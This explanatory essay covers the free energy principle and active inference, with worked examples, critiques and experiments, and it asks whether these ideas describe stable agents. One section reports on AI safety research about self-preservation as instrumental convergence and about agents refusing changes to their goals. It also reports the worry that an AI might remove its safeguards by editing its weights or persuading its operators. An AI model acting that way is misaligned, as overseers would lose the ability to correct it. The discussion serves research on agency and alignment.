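# The free energy principle and active inference as a physical theory of agency

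## Background: persistence, inference and what a stable agent would be

The free energy principle is a mathematical claim that anything that stays distinct from its surroundings, whether a bacterium or a brain, behaves as if it were gathering evidence for its own existence. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed it in the 2000s as a theory of the brain. Active inference, the account of perception and action that he and his colleagues built on it, has since spread to psychiatry, robotics and economics. Some people who write about advanced AI think these ideas may provide a physical theory of what every agent must be like, however capable it becomes.

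On this account, agents are self-evidencing systems, which perceive and act to raise the evidence for the model they embody. The account also holds that such systems are reflectively stable, meaning that one able to rewrite itself would choose to keep its goals and its way of deciding.

"Evidence" here is a quantity that one can calculate, and the calculation is the easiest way in.

### Free energy in a warm room

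A generative model is a joint probability distribution over hidden states, s, and the observations they cause, o. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, builds it from a prior and a likelihood. The prior, p(s), gives the probability of each hidden state before any observation. The likelihood, p(o|s), gives the probability of an observation given a hidden state. The claim is only that the brain computes as if it had such a model, so the model need not be written out anywhere in the brain. In this literature, "belief" means only a probability distribution.

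Suppose that someone wakes in the dark in a room that is usually warm. Her prior for "warm" is 0.8 and for "cold" 0.2. She shivers with probability 0.1 if the room is warm and 0.7 if it is cold. Tonight she shivers. The model gives that observation a total probability of

p(shiver) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22.

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of this probability, −ln 0.22, or 1.514 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). Improbable observations have high surprisal. Statisticians call the probability of an observation under a model the evidence for that model, so low surprisal is the same thing as high evidence.

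Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each hidden state given the shiver. For "warm" it is 0.08 / 0.22, or 0.364. The shiver therefore changes the more probable state from warm to cold.

Now let q stand for whatever belief she actually holds, right or wrong. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far q lies from another distribution p:

KL(q || p) = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s)].

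It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. Variational free energy adds the divergence of q from the posterior to the surprisal:

F = KL(q || posterior) − ln p(o).

Since the divergence is never negative, F is never below the surprisal. If she ignores the shiver and stays at her prior, F is 1.913. If she moves to the posterior, F falls to 1.514. If she overshoots the posterior, F is higher than 1.514 (last row of the table).

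| Belief that the room is warm | KL from the posterior | Surprisal | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (the prior) | 0.399 | 1.514 | 1.913 |
| 0.5 | 0.039 | 1.514 | 1.553 |
| 0.364 (the posterior) | 0 | 1.514 | 1.514 |
| 0.1 | 0.183 | 1.514 | 1.697 |

The surprisal column stays constant because a change of belief lowers an upper bound on surprise without changing the surprise itself. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) makes this point in response to the frequent claim that minimising free energy minimises surprise. To get below 1.514, she needs a different observation. If she turns on a heater and stops shivering, the new observation has probability 0.78 under the same model, and its surprisal is only 0.248. Her action has changed the observation to fit the model, whereas perception changes the belief to fit the observation. The prior serves both as a forecast of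 a warm room and as a target for the heater, and the whole theory of agency is built on this double use.

Why bother with F at all, if the surprisal is there to be computed? With two hidden states it is. With thirty yes-or-no facts about the world, the sum that gives p(o) has over a billion terms. F has an equivalent form,

F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(o, s)],

which contains the generative model and the belief but not the posterior. An algorithm can therefore search for a good q among some restricted, manageable family of distributions. Gershman's illustration is a guess at a person's height and weight from their gender: one can treat height and weight as unrelated, which makes the sums easy and the answer slightly wrong. When the true posterior lies outside the family, F stays above the surprisal however long the search goes on. None of this is peculiar to neuroscience. Machine-learning engineers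 use the same quantity with its sign reversed, under the name "evidence lower bound", as the tutorial paper *Active inference* (2019) points out.

F is called a free energy because it has the form of an energy minus an entropy. The name misleads people into thinking of heat and work. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) states that F is not the free energy of statistical mechanics. The entropy in F measures the spread of beliefs about the outside world. Minimising F raises that entropy and usually lowers the entropy of the system's own internal states.

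### The principle and the theory of process

So far this is ordinary Bayesian statistics. The free energy principle adds a claim about which systems these statistics describe. Friston and colleagues write that many theories in biology try to explain what things must do in order to exist, whereas the principle starts from the fact that a thing exists and derives what it must be doing. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) sets out the conditions. The system must have a steady state, which is a probability distribution over its states that no longer changes with time, and a Markov blanket, which is a statistical boundary between inside and outside. Given those and some more technical assumptions, one can interpret the internal dynamics as approximate inference about the world beyond the boundary.

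The free energy principle is a theorem, or is intended as one. Friston and colleagues call it almost tautological and compare it with the principle of least action in physics, which can be used to derive the path of a ball but doesn't help anyone throw one. No experiment could refute the free energy principle, but an experiment could show that a particular system doesn't meet its assumptions, in which case the principle doesn't apply to that system.

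Unlike the free energy principle itself, active inference is a theory of the process by which an agent perceives and acts to minimise free energy. Once someone commits to a specific generative model, it makes predictions that can fail. Gershman shows that getting to such predictions takes many further assumptions. Predictive coding, the best-known theory of perception in this family, holds that higher levels of the brain send predictions down and lower levels send errors up. To derive it from the principle, Friston and his co-workers had to assume a hierarchical model, beliefs that factorise into separate Gaussian distributions, a quadratic approximation to the free energy and a particular method of descent. If the brain turns out to work otherwise, any of these assumptions may be wrong, so the failure does not refute the principle. Without the extra assumptions, and for an observer who perceives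 but does not act, Gershman finds no difference between the principle and the older hypothesis that the brain follows Bayes' rule.

Researchers disagree about whether even active inference makes predictions distinctive enough to test. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) cites some who think its predictions are too close to those of other theories, but disagrees with them and points to recent attempts to separate it from rival accounts of cognition. The online essay *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* objects that the principle applies equally well to bacteria and to humans, so it is an odd place to look for an explanation of curiosity or self-reflection, which bacteria have only in a very stretched sense, if at all.

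The complaint was about brains, but it also applies to claims about what every agent must be like. Conclusions about all possible agents need the generality of the free energy principle, while predicting what an agent would do when someone offers to change its code requires details that only a particular generative model supplies. To predict how every agent would respond to such an offer, one would have to show that those details follow from the principle.

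### Agents that would not change themselves

AI safety researchers pictured the ideal agent as an expected utility maximiser well before they took an interest in Friston's picture. Such an agent assigns a number, called a utility, to every outcome, weights each number by the probability of the outcome under a given plan, and picks the plan with the highest total. The usual defence of this rule goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* examines a version of this defence, which holds that an agent that does not maximise expected utility must violate certain axioms, and that an agent that violates them will accept some sequence of choices that leaves it worse off than it could have been.

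Like the free energy principle, expected utility theory rules out very little until someone specifies the utilities. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* gives a construction that works for any behaviour. If each action the agent in fact takes is assigned utility 1 and every other action 0, the agent counts as a perfect maximiser.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means. A machine does better if it keeps running and has resources, whether its goal is to cure a disease or win at chess. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) lists self-preservation as a classical case of instrumental convergence and reports that a model of agency based on active inference accounts for it.

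Keeping one's goals is another such means. A father offered a pill that would make him indifferent to his daughter, and perfectly content about it, will refuse. He knows he would be happy afterwards, but he judges the pill by what would happen to her, because that is what he cares about now. An agent is reflectively stable if it would refuse, on the same grounds, every such change to its goals or its method of making decisions. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent stable in some respect if it would only build successors that think as it does in that respect. He contrasts a paperclip maximiser, which builds only more paperclip maximisers, with a satisficer, which is content with any plan that clears some threshold. The satisficer is not stable, because it would approve of another satisficer but might equally approve of a maximiser, which would also clear the threshold.

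*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalised the argument behind the father's refusal, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three assumptions that the argument needs. The agent has to evaluate future scenarios by its current goals, it has to foresee how the modification would change its later conduct, and the goals themselves must not favour the change. A father who cared only about his own contentment would take the pill, and so would one who did not know what was in it. Some common learning algorithms fail these conditions, including Q-learning, which estimates the value of an action without regard to how the system will behave later. Where the conditions do hold, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent will leave its utility function alone if it rewrites itself only when that function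 measures a strict gain.

An agent can have reason to change how it makes decisions even when it has no reason to change its goals. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a puzzle in which a perfect predictor of the agent tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money, and an agent that follows either of the two standard decision theories will refuse. If such an agent foresaw the game, it would want to rewrite itself into one that pays, even though it would still want money just as much.

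Demski and colleagues prove, in outline, that a decision theory which chooses its whole policy in advance avoids this trap and never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof assumes that rewards depend only on the agent's behaviour, not on the reasoning behind it. They are not very satisfied with the result, because a single calculation settles everything at the start. An earlier self therefore never has to trust a later one whose choices it cannot foresee, whereas a real agent would have to.

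They worry that engineers may build a system that avoids harming people, and verify that it does, only for the system to remove the safeguard later when it has both a reason and an opportunity. It might edit its own code or weights, or persuade its operators to do so. Greater capability does not obviously help. The online article *reflective degree of freedom* contrasts an AI that misunderstands general relativity, which will probably correct itself as it improves, with one that wants the wrong thing, which will not. Stable properties also help researchers predict what a system far more capable than themselves will be like. They cannot know how it will be built, but if it can alter anything about itself, what it would decline to alter is a fair guide.

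Researchers disagree about how urgent this is. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, acknowledged that the language models of that time showed no obvious problem of this kind, but proposed a way later models might develop one. Stability also does not guarantee quality, since a paperclip maximiser can be stable. A reply to the essay *Why Reflective Stability is Important* adds that an agent may keep its decision rule simply because the rule leads it to conclude, wrongly, that no better one exists.

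The expected utility maximiser has been researchers' default candidate for the stable form a very capable agent would eventually take, mostly because its instabilities are less obvious than those of the alternatives. Active inference is a competing proposal with a stronger claim, that an agent whose basic activity is to continue being itself is stable by construction.

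## 2005 to 2016: from a theory of the brain to self-evidencing

In 2005 Friston's theory concerned how the cortex perceives, and did not yet address what an organism must do to keep existing. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) traces most of the theory's parts to Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century scientist who described perception as unconscious inference, and to machine learning, where Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp were already minimising variational free energy in 1993. Friston added the idea that action should minimise the same quantity.

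### From the cortex to survival

The survival argument appeared in 2006, in a form that Millidge and colleagues describe as intuitive and heuristic. It starts from the fact that an organism can survive in only a few of its body's physically possible states. A human body can stay near 37 °C for eighty years, but not near 25 °C. Over a long enough period, a living thing's states therefore cluster, and states outside the cluster are improbable for that kind of creature. Improbable states have high surprisal, so a creature that stays alive must keep its surprisal low on average.

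The long-run average has a familiar name. If a creature spends a fraction p(s) of its time in state s, that state contributes p(s) × −ln p(s) to the average, and the sum over all states is

H(s) = −Σ p(s) ln p(s),

which is the entropy of the creature's states. Suppose that a thermometer divides body temperature into ten bands. A mammal that spends 90% of its time in one band and 5% in each of the two beside it has an entropy of 0.394 nats. If its temperature wandered evenly through all ten, the entropy would be 2.303. *Waking and dreaming consciousness* (2012) draws the conclusion that by minimising surprise, living things resist the general tendency to disorder. They don't break the second law of thermodynamics in doing so, as Millidge and colleagues point out, because they consume energy and raise the entropy of their surroundings.

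An organism cannot calculate the entropy of its own states over a lifetime. By 2010 Friston had proposed that the brain minimises free energy as a proxy. Free energy is never below surprisal, so if its average is low, average surprisal is low too.

There are two weak points here. A corpse in a cellar also keeps to one temperature band, so low entropy can't be sufficient for being alive. The other weakness is less obvious. Average surprisal equals entropy only if the probabilities in the formula are the true long-run frequencies. If they come from a model m that differs from the frequencies, the average is higher:

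average surprisal under m = H(s) + KL(true frequencies || m's probabilities).

A creature must have low entropy to have low average surprisal under its model, but it can have low entropy and still have very high surprisal.

### The dark room

Critics asked why, on this theory, animals don't find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing unexpected would ever happen to them. The 2012 paper is a conversation among its three authors, in which Chris Thornton, speaking as an information theorist, turns the objection into a dilemma. If a creature brings no interpretation to its senses, so that the probability of a signal is just how often it occurs, then the dark room is the best place to be. If it may instead interpret its signals however it likes, the dark room is no problem, but only because any behaviour would count as reducing surprise. For example, someone who turns up for a football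 match and finds the players running round the edge of the pitch can remove the surprise by deciding that this is an athletics meeting.

Friston replies that surprise exists only relative to a model, and that evolution, development and learning have already shaped a creature's model. He distinguishes the entropy of the signals alone, H(s), which a dark room minimises, from the average surprisal of those signals under the model, H(s|m), which the creature minimises.

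A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose a person's model assigns a probability of 0.9 to light and 0.1 to darkness, a cave animal's model assigns 0.01 to light and 0.99 to darkness, and it is light outdoors 90% of the time.

| Place | Entropy of the signals | Average surprisal for the person | Average surprisal for the cave animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 2.303 | 0.010 |
| Outdoors | 0.325 | 0.325 | 4.146 |

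The person does better outdoors, although the signals there are less predictable, and the cave animal does better in the dark. Friston mentions such animals, which biologists call troglophiles.

This answers the simple form of the objection, which people still raise. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeats it in his most recent book, and a 2026 review of the textbook *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* responds, much as Friston did, that the model differs between species and individuals.

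This reply risks being circular, though. In the table, the person goes outdoors and the cave animal goes into the dark under the same rule, and only the numbers 0.9 and 0.01 account for the difference. If someone did sit in a dark room for months, a defender of the theory could say that her model must have given darkness a high probability. To explain why the person in the table goes outdoors, the defender needs a reason for the 0.9 other than the fact that she goes outdoors.

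Friston calls the circularity deliberate and compares it with natural selection, where an animal is here because it is fit and counts as fit because it is here. The comparison is fair, but biologists get past the tautology by finding out independently what a trait does for an animal, and free energy theorists still have to find out independently what the priors are. This is feasible for some priors. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) gives aversions to dehydration and low blood sugar as examples of innate priors, and a physiologist can measure the limits of blood sugar without watching which rooms an animal prefers. An innate prior for poetry seems much harder to establish independently.

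Andy Clark, the philosopher in the conversation, is sympathetic to the theory but worries that it is "a little bit too accommodating", because so many ways of life are compatible with it. He considers it an open empirical question how much of the human mind follows directly from the principle and how much from the accidents of history. Thornton objects more sharply that the principle depends on all those accidental influences working but cannot explain them.

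Later authors wrote the priors into the equations. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) gives the agent prior preferences, a distribution over outcomes that it acts to bring about. A human's preferences make a long stay in the dark improbable, though a bat's might not. This makes Friston's reply more explicit but doesn't explain where the preferences come from. It also doesn't explain why creatures seek out things they have never met, which involves more than not staying still. The 2013 paper had separated that question from the dark room. *The Problems with Prediction* (2017) likewise treats the dark room as several worries, about whether the theory has any content, about which surroundings it sends an animal to, and about exploration. Friston's 2012 answer deals best with the worry about surroundings.

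Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, discussed people who want surprise for its own sake. An animal might explore because what it learns will make its future more predictable. But people also dance and ride rollercoasters, and it is not obvious that these reduce prediction error even in the long run. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), replied that a goal is a prediction with high precision, meaning that it is held with high confidence. Some predictions about the state of the body have high precision from birth, while others acquire it through habit, or from parents and peers. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, describe this as a bias towards optimism, in which one predicts a full stomach, finds it empty, and eats to make the prediction come true.

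"Optimism" is a poor word for acting on expectations. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) observes that an animal that sought out the dark would also be following its expectations, and nobody would call it optimistic. The content of the other animal's predictions is what makes it leave the dark room, as the 2012 reply had already argued.

Klein had asked in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) whether a brain could work like this. He found the predictive coding solutions to the dark room problem either at odds with the evidence or impossible to compute in practice. He thought the free energy principle might avoid these objections, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of real creatures. In the 2020 exchange he added a comparison with linguistics, where a theory of syntax can fit all the sentences people accept and still be wrong about how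 they produce them. Similarly, a set of priors could fit everything a person does and still be wrong about her brain.

### Evidence for oneself

In 2016 the philosopher Jakob Hohwy described the brain as self-evidencing, his term for what a creature does when it minimises surprise. Friston and his co-workers have since applied the term to anything that maintains a steady state.

Low surprisal under a model m means high evidence for that model, p(o|m), so a creature that keeps its surprisal low accumulates evidence for its model. The further claim is that the creature itself is the model. Clark counts the shape of the body and the early wiring of the brain as parts of the model. Friston cites Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 cybernetics theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If the creature is the model, it accumulates evidence for itself by staying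 alive.

In the table's example, one moment of light is 90 times as probable under the person's model as under the cave animal's. If the moments are independent, these ratios multiply, so ten moments of light are about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ times as probable under the person's model.

But the person also chose to be outdoors. A self-evidencing creature constantly steers its observations towards what its model predicts, and a scientist who ran an experiment that way would not convince her colleagues. The word "evidence" is still correct, but only because p(o|m) does not depend on how the observation came about. The accumulated evidence measures how well a creature fits the surroundings it keeps to, and is not an independent test of anything.

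People use "self-evidencing" in two senses, and much of the later argument about agency depends on which one they mean. In the weaker sense, an outside observer can describe a system as if it were gathering evidence for itself. For example, a thin layer of liquid heated from below forms a regular pattern of rolling currents, known as Bénard cells, that lasts as long as the heat does. Millidge and colleagues list this pattern among their examples of a steady state. If it also has a suitable boundary, an observer could write down a model for which its persistence is evidence, even though the currents do nothing to keep the heat on.

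In the motivational sense, the system wants to continue. It would have to represent its own continuation as a possible outcome and choose plans on that basis, so that if someone blocked one plan, it would try another.

The mathematics supports the as-if sense. In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) make the technical claim that a thing at steady state "can be construed as" performing a simple sort of inference. Their informal gloss, that anything that exists "is actively seeking evidence for its existence", is easy to read as describing a motive. Friston is similarly ambiguous in the 2012 conversation, where he offers the principle as advice, "avoid surprises and you will last longer", and soon afterwards describes it as only a characterisation of the biological systems that exist.

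Even a system that has motives need not be trying to stay alive. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that high-precision predictions have no fixed hierarchy, and they mention the hunger striker and the martyr. A hunger striker's firmest prediction is that she will not eat. She keeps making it true, and so keeps gathering evidence for a model of herself as someone who refuses food, while her body fails. On this account, the "self" is whatever the most confident predictions describe. Anyone arguing from self-evidencing to self-preservation therefore has to establish first that the system is self-evidencing in the motivational sense, and then that this self includes the body or machine that would be preserved.

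### Neurons in a dish

In a reply to Sun and Firestone, Seth and his co-authors (2020) argue that the principle's lasting value lies in the testable hypotheses it generates. The best-known attempts to derive and test such hypotheses are two experiments on living neurons, both with Friston as a co-author.

In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) grew cortical neurons from mouse embryos and human stem cells on chips that could stimulate the cells and record from them, and connected the chips to a simple version of the arcade game Pong. Eight electrodes conveyed the ball's position, and activity in other regions of the culture moved the paddle up or down. The cells got no reward in the usual sense. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same 100 Hz burst for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable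 stimulation at 5 Hz, and the ball restarted in a random direction. If neurons act to avoid surprising input, they should learn to hit the ball.

The main comparison covered 399 sessions of twenty minutes, including 138 with human cells from 11 cultures and 101 with mouse cells from 9. The controls were chips without cells, a paddle driven by random noise, and cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball. Only the cultures that received information about the ball had longer rallies in the last fifteen minutes than in the first five. The human cells started worse than the empty chips and finished slightly ahead of the mouse cells. The cultures did not seem to retain what they learned from one session to the next.

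Kagan and colleagues varied the feedback in a further 486 sessions. Some cultures received the full version. For others, silence replaced the bursts, and the ball still restarted at random after a miss. A third group received no feedback, and the ball bounced and stayed in play. Only the cultures with the full version improved over time, although those with silence did better than those with no feedback. The researchers infer that the cells learn more when the outcome of a miss is more unpredictable.

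Their measurements inside the cultures fit this less well. They used the entropy of the cells' own activity as a proxy for surprise. It rose after random stimulation, as they had predicted, but it was higher still after silence, even though the cells learned less from silence. They call the results supportive but not conclusive. The design also makes the results harder to interpret, because the hit and miss signals differ in rate and duration as well as in predictability. Kagan and colleagues note that high firing rates are known to strengthen connections between neurons, so the burst after a hit might stabilise whatever the cells had just done, even if they were not avoiding surprise. A slow four-second miss signal that was identical every time would help separate the two explanations.

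Most of the public criticism was about the title. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023), thirty researchers in all, objected to the claim that a single layer of neurons had shown intelligent and sentient behaviour. Tara Spires-Jones, commenting for the Science Media Centre when the study came out, thought it "super cool" but unsurprising, and described what the cells did as simple circuit responses. In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied that by "sentience" they had meant only responsiveness to sensory impressions, just as "surprise" in this literature means only improbability. They suggested that papers should include glossaries. Their defence makes "sentience" an as-if description, and a dish being sentient in this sense is no evidence that it wants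 anything.

The other experiment, the last in a series, involved perception without action, and its predictions were much more exact. *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* (2015) reported that neurons in a dish can separate two mixed signals, much as a guest at a party follows one voice among several. *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy* (Isomura and Friston, 2018) asked whether the neurons' responses were consistent with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. Consistency is a weak test of a theory that can describe almost anything. In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) set out to predict the neurons' learning before it happened.

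Researchers stimulated cortical cells from rat embryos through 32 electrodes. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random. Half of the electrodes followed the first source with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.25, and the other half had these probabilities reversed. Training consisted of 100 sessions, each with 256 seconds of pulses and 244 seconds of rest. During training, some cells came to respond mainly to the first source and others mainly to the second.

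For the prediction, Isomura and colleagues first fitted a simple network model in which the response x to an input o settles at

x = sig(W·o + h),

where W holds the strengths of the connections, h is the firing threshold and sig is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A Bayesian observer who must work out which source is on arrives at a belief of the same form,

s = σ(ln A·o + ln D),

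where σ is again such a function, A holds what the observer has learned about how the sources produce the inputs, and D is the prior probability that a source is on. One can then read the response of the cells as a belief, the connections as learned knowledge and part of the threshold as a prior. The quantity that the network model minimises, L, has exactly the form of variational free energy for this observer. Following L downhill also gives a rule for how the connections should change.

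Isomura and colleagues estimated the starting values from the first 10 sessions and ran the rule forward to session 100 without further data. Across 30 experiments, the error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4%, and they report predicting more than 80% of the responses in the final session. The response figure is stronger evidence because it compares the prediction with recordings, whereas the "observed" connection strengths are estimates from the same network model.

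They also used drugs to shift the supposed prior. Bicuculline makes neurons more excitable, which in the model corresponds to expecting the sources to be on (D = 0.8 instead of the correct 0.5). Diazepam makes them less excitable, which corresponds to D = 0.2. Cells given either drug learned to separate the sources less well, as did the simulated observer with either wrong prior. This result is weaker support for the model, because many theories predict that a culture with abnormal excitability will learn badly.

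*Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* (2025), a review of this line of work, considers the 2023 study the most direct evidence so far that such networks perform variational inference. The study is good evidence for a particular account of how these cells learn. Isomura and colleagues present it in their title as validation of the free energy principle, but different learning curves would have counted only against their model of the network. Since L and the free energy are the same function, a neuroscientist unaware of Friston's work could have proposed L as a model of neurons and made all the same predictions. Isomura and colleagues think the free energy reading adds a reason why the rule balances strengthening connections among active cells against keeping overall activity in check.

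## 2013 to 2019: Markov blankets and the derivation from physics

The survival argument of 2006 held that living things must keep their free energy low. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) conceded that this was somewhat tautological and reversed it, arguing that any system that exists will appear to minimise free energy. The new version required only a system whose statistics settle down over time and a boundary between its inside and its outside, so the system did not need a brain or a living body.

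"Appear" is his word, and he repeats it throughout, so this is self-evidencing in the as-if sense.

### A boundary made of probabilities

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in the 1980s for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects. A variable's blanket is a set of other variables that, once known, leave the rest of the diagram with nothing to add about that variable. The blanket consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

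Suppose clouds cause rain, rain wets the pavement, a street-cleaning lorry also wets the pavement, and people slip when it is wet. The Markov blanket of "rain" is then the clouds, the pavement and the lorry. Someone who knows about all three learns nothing more about the rain from hearing that a neighbour slipped. The lorry belongs in the blanket because a wet pavement is weaker evidence of rain if the lorry has just passed.

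For Pearl, a blanket shows which variables a calculation can leave out. Friston used it to describe physical boundaries. If forces act only over short distances, two things that are far apart can affect each other only through whatever lies between them, and the things in between form a blanket. (Whether Pearl's tool can do this job became a major dispute after 2020.) In symbols, with e for the external states, b for the blanket and i for the internal states, the condition is

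p(e, i | b) = p(e | b) p(i | b).

Internal and external states can still be correlated. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) gives the example of vision, where the position of an object is an external state, the light falling on the retina is a blanket state, and activity in the visual cortex is an internal state. The cortical activity is correlated with the object's position, but only through the light on the retina.

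Friston then divides the blanket into sensory states and active states. Sensory states influence the inside, which does not directly influence them. Active states influence the outside, which does not directly influence them. His main example is a living cell.

| States | In a cell | No direct influence from |
|---|---|---|
| External | the surroundings | internal states |
| Sensory | the surface of the membrane | internal states |
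| Active | the filaments of the skeleton beneath it | external states |
| Internal | the chemistry inside | external states |

Influence can therefore travel in a loop, from the surroundings to the membrane, then to the inner chemistry, and through the skeleton back to the surroundings. Biologists and roboticists would recognise this as the cycle of perception and action.

According to Friston, a candle flame has no Markov blanket because the gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern of interactions almost as soon as it forms. A blanket has to change slowly compared with the states on either side of it. A cell membrane meets this condition, even though its molecules are always moving.

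### The primordial soup

Friston claimed that Markov blankets are almost inevitable wherever forces act at short range, and that lifelike behaviour follows from them. To support this, he simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 subsystems, which can be pictured as large molecules. Each had a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" variables that obeyed the Lorenz equations, a standard model of chaotic motion. Subsystems within one unit of distance influenced each other's electrochemistry. They repelled each other strongly at close range, but attracted each other when their electrochemical states were in step. A pull towards the centre kept the soup together. He prevented a randomly chosen third of the subsystems from influencing their neighbours' electrochemistry.

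With some settings the subsystems moved about like a gas or blew each other apart, and with others they formed something like a crystal. With most settings the soup settled after about 1,000 simulated seconds into a cluster whose parts kept moving. Friston ran the simulation for 2,048 seconds and looked for a Markov blanket in the last 256.

He recorded which subsystems had influenced which in a matrix A, and from it computed

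B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA.

The three terms correspond to a subsystem's effects, its causes and the other causes of its effects, as in Pearl's definition. The leading eigenvector of B scores each subsystem by how densely it is connected with the rest. Friston took the eight highest scorers as the internal subsystems. The other subsystems that B linked to those eight formed the blanket, which he divided into sensory and active subsystems according to whether external subsystems influenced them. The remaining 82 subsystems were external.

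When he plotted their positions, the eight formed a small loop surrounded by the blanket. The active subsystems supported the sensory ones, much as a cell's skeleton supports its surface. He thought the result looked remarkably like a virus.

The picture is less of a discovery than it seems, because this procedure labels eight subsystems "internal" in any soup, and if forces act only at short range, the neighbours of a tight cluster must surround it. Friston himself says the closeness of the internal subsystems is unsurprising. His tests of what the cluster did are more informative.

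He first tested whether internal electrochemistry could predict external movement. He condensed the internal activity of the last 512 seconds into 32 patterns and looked for a linear relation between them and the motion of each external subsystem. As a control, he repeated the analysis with the external record reversed in time. Five of the 82 subsystems showed a stronger relation in the real data than any did in the control. One of the five was the subsystem furthest from the internal cluster.

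Friston puts the probability of this happening by chance at 0.00052. The binomial formula gives that figure for six or more subsystems, and 0.0034 for five or more. It also treats the 82 subsystems as independent, although they interact constantly. The internal and external states probably did have some dependence, but "predict" overstates it, because the patterns used internal activity from up to 16 seconds after a movement as well as before it. Friston compares the effect to Christiaan Huygens's pendulum clocks, which synchronized through tiny movements of the beam they hung from. He leaves open whether the internal states were predicting external events or helping to cause them.

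Next he damaged the cluster by stopping the active, sensory or internal subsystems from influencing their neighbours' electrochemistry. He left the mechanical forces alone and followed the soup for another 512 seconds. The structure came apart each time, most completely when he damaged the internal subsystems. He took this as evidence that the cluster had been maintaining itself.

The equations allow a simpler explanation. Subsystems attract each other only when they are in step, and they get into step by influencing each other's electrochemistry, so blocking that influence removes the attraction. *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* takes a similar view of the whole simulation, arguing that what Friston calls inference is a natural consequence of Newtonian and electrochemical interactions. Friston could agree, since he claims only that the cluster appears to infer. But then the simulation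 supports the claim that the cluster can be described in terms of inference, and gives no reason to think that inference held it together.

### From random motion to belief

The general argument does not depend on the soup. Friston sketched it in 2013, and *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (Friston, 2019) sets it out at length. The argument has several steps, each with its own assumption, and a three-variable example is enough to check them all.

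A simple example is a row of three metal blocks, each touching the next. The first represents the outside, the second the blanket and the third the inside. Their temperatures, measured as departures from the usual value, are e, b and i. Each block exchanges heat with its neighbours. The outside and inside blocks also lose heat to the air, the inside block faster, and small random disturbances keep all three temperatures fluctuating. For simplicity, the blanket is not divided into sensory and active parts.

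Friston begins with an equation for random motion, known as a Langevin equation:

dx/dt = f(x) + noise.

Here x lists every state of the whole system, outside as well as inside, and f is the flow, which is the average rate and direction of change at each point. The assumptions are that change depends only on the present state, and that the noise is Gaussian, averages zero and fluctuates too fast for one moment to be correlated with the next. A system with a memory can still qualify if one adds its history to the list of states, though Millidge and colleagues find this somewhat unintuitive. For the blocks, in suitable units, the equations are

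de/dt = −2e + b + noise

db/dt = e − 2b + i + noise

di/dt = b − 4i + noise.

The second assumption is that the system has a steady state. If a thousand copies of the blocks start at different temperatures, the spread of temperatures across the copies eventually stops changing, even though the temperatures in each copy keep fluctuating. That unchanging spread is the steady-state density, p(x). In 2013 Friston assumed that the system is ergodic, meaning that the proportion of time it spends in a state equals the probability of finding it there. Millidge and colleagues call the existence of a steady state an axiom of the theory, and Friston and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they assume it "stipulatively".

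The blocks do have a steady state. It is a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and its precision matrix (the inverse of the matrix of variances and covariances) is

| | e | b | i |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e** | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| **b** | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **i** | 0 | −1 | 4 |

Given a steady state, one can rewrite the flow in terms of the density:

f = Γ∇ln p − Q∇ln p.

The symbol ∇ln p is the direction in which log probability rises fastest, Γ is the strength of the noise, and Q is a matrix that turns the direction sideways. The first term therefore climbs towards more probable states and exactly offsets the scattering caused by the noise. The second term circulates among states of equal probability. Friston compares the combination to walking up a winding mountain path. In the monograph he calls this the key result on which most of the work rests. He assumes for simplicity that the noise is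 equally strong in every direction and that Q is the same everywhere, at least locally.
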